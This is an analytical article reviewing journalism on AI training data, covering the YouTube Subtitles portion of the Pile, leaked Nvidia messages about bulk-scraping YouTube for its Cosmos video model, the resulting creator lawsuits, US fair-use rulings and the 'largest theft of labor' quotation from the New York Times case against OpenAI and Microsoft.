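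The facts were available, as he said. EleutherAI had described the subtitles in its paper, and Bloomberg had listed them in 2023. The New York Times had reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Google had trained models on text from YouTube videos on a much larger scale. OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of video, according to Passionfruit's *Hijacking YouTube*, while the 489 million words of subtitles amount to at most about 55,000 hours of speech.

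Gilbertson told Marketplace that her team knew developers had used the dataset, but that "nobody had cracked it open and really reported on what was in there." Machine learning researchers could have read about YouTube Subtitles in 2021, but YouTubers had no practical way to find out whether their channels were in it. After July 16, they could search for their channels by name with Reisner's tool. The reporters also got Anthropic and Salesforce to confirm on the record that they had used the Pile.

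Reisner deserves much of the credit, and not just for the tool. In August 2023, he reported in The Atlantic on Books3, another part of the Pile, after obtaining a copy and identifying more than 180,000 books in it, including works by Margaret Atwood and Zadie Smith. Many authors then sued AI companies. The YouTube story applied much the same idea to the subtitle set, which is far smaller than Books3. Books3 makes up about 12 percent of the Pile by the weight EleutherAI gave each source. Later in 2024, Reisner examined OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles in the Pile, and found more than 138,000 films and episodes, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025).

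Gilbertson and Reisner have not published a full account of who did what. In its introduction to a follow-up interview, *How We Investigated the YouTube videos Swiped to Train AI*, Proof credited only Gilbertson with having "proven" that AI companies used YouTubers' work. That gives too little credit to Reisner, who had already done the same kind of work on books.

### What the creators wanted

Most of the creators in the story were angry, though not all for the same reason. Dave Wiskus, chief executive of Nebula, a streaming service partly owned by its creators, called the practice theft and expected studios to use AI to replace artists. Pakman, who employs four people full time and had nearly 160 videos in the dataset, wanted payment and pointed out that AI companies were already paying some media companies for their work. Dave Farina, who teaches science on YouTube, wanted a conversation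 about compensation or regulation. The company behind Crash Course objected to the lack of consent.

Thorn was the most upset and wrote that the news "made me want to quit writing forever." But Gilbertson found that some creators were close to neutral. One, who makes a history show, told her it was just capitalism "up to its old tricks." Some already used AI tools for research or organization. Several doubted that audiences would ever connect with machine-made videos as they do with a person's work.

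Many of the channel owners Proof contacted did not respond, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each view was.

### Gilbertson's own views

Gilbertson gave her own opinions, mostly about secrecy, in two interviews after the story came out. She told Passionfruit that companies had no obligation to be transparent about training data and often disclosed nothing. This was broadly true in the United States at the time, although Tubefilter pointed out that week that the European Union had just passed a law with rules on the datasets used in AI. She told Marketplace that, according to experts, companies keep their data secret because better data makes better models and they don't want rivals to know what they have, and because revealing their sources may get them sued.

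Gilbertson's list of users was probably incomplete. Finding the companies had taken weeks of reading papers and posts, and she said "there's no reason to believe we've identified every user." She didn't mention that the search was also biased against finding the most secretive companies, since it could only catch those that had published something about their data.

Gilbertson was more restrained about consent and pay than the people she interviewed. She told Marketplace that some creators weren't opposed to sharing their data but wanted to be told, to have a choice and perhaps to be paid. She left payment as an open question for news organizations, whose videos were also in the dataset. She didn't call for a particular law or payment scheme in either interview, but she talked about work being "swiped" and "gobbled up," which suggests she sympathized with the creators.

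Gilbertson told Passionfruit that lawsuits were slow and that proposals to require transparency about copyrighted work had not yet been adopted. Until someone clarified the rules, she said, "I expect big tech will continue to write their own." She also thought the bargain behind the internet was changing. People had got used to companies tracking them to sell them things, but now companies were taking what people made, including ordinary users' Instagram posts and restaurant reviews.

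### Reisner's larger count

Reisner investigated the use of YouTube videos again in September 2025, without Gilbertson. He reported in The Atlantic that technology companies had used datasets containing more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. That is about 90 times as many videos as in YouTube Subtitles. According to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos*, he extracted the videos' identifiers from more than a dozen datasets, looked them up on YouTube, and found nearly 50,000 videos from TED and at least 33,000 from the BBC.

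Reisner named Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent as users, based on research papers and conversations with AI developers. Only Meta, Amazon and Nvidia replied, and all three said they believed their use was legal.

These datasets matter more to the question of competition because developers used the videos themselves, in some cases to build products that generate video. But the link between dataset and model is still uncertain, as it was in 2024. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reprints The Atlantic's warning to users of its search tool that a video's presence in a dataset does not prove that a company trained on it.

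Pakman's work appeared again, this time with more than 15,000 videos. He told Nieman Lab he understood that AI training often involves scraping public data, but the datasets held so much of his work that he no longer thought its presence was "incidental." To him it looked like extraction on a large scale.

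## Leaked messages, court filings and company records, 2024 to 2026

Gilbertson's next AI story came from internal Nvidia Slack messages and emails leaked to Proof. On August 9, 2024, less than a month after the subtitle investigation, she and Rina Palta reported that Nvidia itself was downloading whole YouTube videos in bulk to train a model that generates video. The July story had connected Nvidia only to subtitles that EleutherAI collected.

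404 Media, a technology news site, reported on the same Slack channel first, in an article published earlier that month whose headline included a phrase from the leak, "A Human Lifetime." Gilbertson and Palta credited 404 Media near the top of their story. Because both outlets read the same channel, Proof's story isn't independent confirmation, but two newsrooms did look at the messages and think they were genuine. Nvidia did not dispute the messages in the statement Proof published.

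### Nvidia's "video data factory"

Soon after OpenAI announced its video-generating model, Sora, in February 2024, Nvidia's leaders decided to compete, according to Proof News' *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model*. "We need one Sora like model," wrote Sanja Fidler, a vice president of AI research. Within days Nvidia had put more than a hundred people on the project, including staff from its humanoid robot, self-driving and digital human teams. They were preparing to train a foundation model, known internally as Cosmos, a general model that the company could later adapt for particular products.

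The team gathered video datasets from around the internet, ranging from hundreds of clips to hundreds of millions. It soon concentrated on YouTube, downloading collections that others had scraped and scraping more videos itself. By May it had built a system that could obtain and prepare 80 years of video every day. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of research, called this "a video data factory" in an email to the company's leadership. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, replied to everyone, "Great update."

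Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, so the system could get through a million hours of video in a day and a half. Gilbertson and Palta did not report how long Nvidia kept up that rate or how many videos it ended up with. Their hypothesis, according to the ingredients label, was that Nvidia had downloaded "millions of videos without permission." This is very likely true. If the videos averaged ten minutes, a single day at full capacity would cover about four million of them.

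Some uneasy employees asked about copyright and legal clearance. When one asked on Slack whether the team had legal approval to download YouTube data, Liu answered that it was "an executive decision" and that there was "umbrella approval for all of the data." After another meeting about permissions, Liu asked whether they should download all of Netflix too. When an employee circulated articles about Hollywood's fear of AI, Liu replied that the work would lead to no publications, so there would be "no negative sentiment."

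Staff also worried that YouTube might notice the scale of the downloading and block their IP addresses. One suggested Bright Data, which supplies substitute addresses for scraping. Another had found that restarting a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud service solved the problem, and a third planned to mention this in an update for "JHH," apparently Huang.

These messages are good evidence that managers heard the questions and told people to carry on, but weaker evidence of what Nvidia's lawyers thought. The umbrella approval may have followed detailed legal advice, which a company would normally keep out of a Slack channel with many readers.

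In the documents, Nvidia employees discussed how to get videos from Netflix and Discovery, and clips from the film site IMDb, but there was no sign that Nvidia took anything from Netflix or Discovery. Gilbertson and Palta said so plainly in the story, and "Eyes" in their headline means only that Nvidia was interested. But someone who read only the headline could easily think that Nvidia had copied Netflix's catalog.

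The sample size entry on the ingredients label doesn't include the number of messages, because Proof wanted to protect its source. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the quotations came from a few dozen messages or many thousands.

### Nvidia's defense

Nvidia told Proof that it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law." Its spokesperson argued that copyright protects particular expressions but not facts or ideas, which anyone may learn and use. She added that fair use covers transformative uses of a work, such as training a model.

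Nvidia's point about facts is correct, but to train on a video, the company has to copy its pictures and sound, which are expression. So the defense depends on fair use. Nvidia also didn't mention YouTube's terms of service in its statement.

Managers had told staff that the videos were for research. A person familiar with the project, who asked Proof not to name them, thought this was an excuse to avoid paying for licensed data. The messages referred to commercial products, and Nvidia did not respond directly when Proof asked how that fit with the research explanation. A commercial purpose counts against a fair-use defense, though it doesn't defeat one by itself. Nvidia also had deals to license pictures and video from Shutterstock and Getty for other AI projects.

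### The creators' lawsuits

Later in August 2024, YouTube creator David Millette sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, seeking to represent other creators in a class action. 404 Media, describing the effect of its own work, reported that the suit came after its investigation. The timing alone doesn't establish which articles Millette's complaint cites.

The evidence is firmer for the second suit. On November 26, 2025, the owners of H3H3 Productions and two golf channels, Mr.ShortGame Golf and Golfholics, accused Nvidia of bypassing protective measures to scrape millions of videos for Cosmos. Their complaint cites the internal messages that 404 Media published, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Proof's account of the restarted virtual machine would support the plaintiffs' argument, but Bloomberg Law mentions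 only 404 Media.

The same three channels sued Apple in 2026, again alleging that the company had bypassed YouTube's protections to scrape millions of videos. According to a machine-written OECD summary, Apple replied that the videos were publicly accessible and asked the court to dismiss the case. It is unclear which reporting the complaint cites. Gilbertson and Reisner had not accused Apple itself of scraping YouTube.

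There is therefore no good evidence that Gilbertson's work led to any of the three suits. For Nvidia, most of the credit seems to belong to 404 Media.

### Where fair use stands

US courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025 two California judges found fair use in authors' lawsuits against Meta and Anthropic, but one judge warned that such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times article *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't decide the larger question.

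Colliander (2026) also noted in *Microsoftchef internt* that a Munich court ruled that summer that Suno, an AI music company, had infringed copyright by training on protected songs.

The later suits against Nvidia and Apple could go differently from the authors' cases because they also concern how the companies got the videos. Bypassing a technical barrier is a separate legal claim from copying the videos behind it, so a judge who thought training was fair use might still let that claim go ahead.

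The biggest test is the case The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Other news organizations joined, including the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the publisher Ziff Davis. On September 4, 2026, both companies and the news organizations asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. PPC Land, a marketing news site, contrasted OpenAI's count of 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in 20 million chat logs with the publishers' count of 10.8 million articles taken. The figures don't contradict each other, because OpenAI was measuring what came out of its product and the publishers were measuring what went in.

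The case was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

### "Largest theft of labor"

Gilbertson wrote about that case on September 19, 2026, in an article headlined *AI Training May Be History's "Largest Theft of Labor," Tech Workers Warned*. Proof News summarized the article as an account of tech workers' concerns about "hoovering up training data."

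The news organizations' 92-page brief for summary judgment opens with two quotations from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science and a professor at Northwestern University, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*. The court unsealed the brief on Thursday, September 17. A more heavily redacted version was already public. In one document, Hecht wrote that people would come to see large models' use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions." In another, he called it perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history."

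The first quotation is a prediction about public opinion. Hecht may well have agreed with the people he was describing, but warning colleagues that the public will call something theft is not a confession. He qualified the second quotation with "perhaps." Constantin also pointed out that Hecht is a research scientist, not a Microsoft board member or the chief executive. Microsoft said his comments were one employee's view, not a legal analysis, and did not represent the company's position.

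It's hard to judge how fair the brief is to him because the publishers' lawyers picked the quotations and the source documents remained under seal. In *‘Largest theft of human labor in history.’*, Mark (2026) repeated this caution from a TechCrunch story.

Gilbertson was not first with this material either. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, spotted the unsealed version on September 17, and the Financial Times, The Washington Post, 404 Media and The New York Times reported on it the same day. TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft* (2026) followed on September 18.

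Gilbertson's headline is more careful than some earlier ones. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor*, dropped the "perhaps" and turned the remark into an admission. Gilbertson kept the doubt with "May Be," and "Warned" suits a prediction. The plural "Tech Workers" is less precise, because both remarks about theft came from Hecht. Other employees did have concerns, but Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* described them as mostly about AI replacing the publishers whose articles it was trained on.

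Those concerns may matter more in court than the word "theft." Judges in fair-use cases weigh whether the copying damages the market for the original. The brief quotes a Microsoft document warning of a "doom loop," in which AI products harm the web that supplies them. It also cites Microsoft data showing that the company's Copilot assistant cut clicks through to news sites by up to 94 percent. That is the worst case, not an average, but it is the defendant's own measurement of harm to the plaintiffs' business. Hecht's other widely quoted remark, that a win for the companies would arguably "make a complete mockery" of fair use, is a scientist's opinion about law.

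Microsoft and OpenAI say that their training is fair use and compare it to a student reading books. They also argue that their models' output is different enough from the articles.

### Drones, robot dogs and hotel agents

Gilbertson published three other pieces at Proof between July and September 2026. These and the article on Hecht appear in the video list that accompanies Proof News' *AI Rejected Your Job Application. Should You Know Why?*, where the newsroom explains that video helps its stories reach more people and makes partnerships with news creators possible. This may be why most of the subjects had already been in the news. She seems to have brought known stories to a wider audience at least as often as she looked for new ones. Other reporters, chiefly Rebecca Plevin and Varsha Bansal, wrote most of the newsroom's coverage of workers that year.

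The September 9 piece on XTEND, which makes AI-powered drones, probably has the strongest documents. Gilbertson used defense deals and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to tie Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr. to the company. Part of the connection was already public. Good Morning America (2026) had reported in March that Eric Trump was an investor in XTEND, an Israeli company with a facility in Tampa, Florida, and that the company had announced a multimillion-dollar Pentagon contract the previous November. Donald Trump Jr.'s link is less direct. He backs another drone firm, Unusual Machines, which is a strategic investor in the XTEND deal, according to Futurism's *The Brothers Grin*.

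Securities filings are good evidence of who has a stake in what, because companies can face penalties for false statements in them, but they can't show that a family connection won anyone a contract. Gilbertson's headline claimed only that the president's family was "positioned to profit," which is the kind of claim filings can support.

On September 30 she reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was buying robot dogs from Boston Dynamics. NBC News had revealed the agency's interest a month earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported in late August that ICE had posted a market-research notice and draft specifications. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) cited a Department of Homeland Security funding document for the figure of up to $2 million that the agency wanted to spend. The document described using the robots for inspection and for assessing hazards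 in places that could be dangerous for people. Gilbertson's headline, *ICE Agents Will Be Backed By Robots*, is broader and could suggest that robots would take part in arrests.

The July 29 piece was lighter. It covered the AI concierges and booking agents that Hilton, Marriott, IHG and other hotel brands were introducing, and illustrated how people felt about them with a viral recording of a phone call. Such a recording can show what talking to one of these agents is like, but it is poor evidence of how often the calls go badly, since people tend to share the strange ones.
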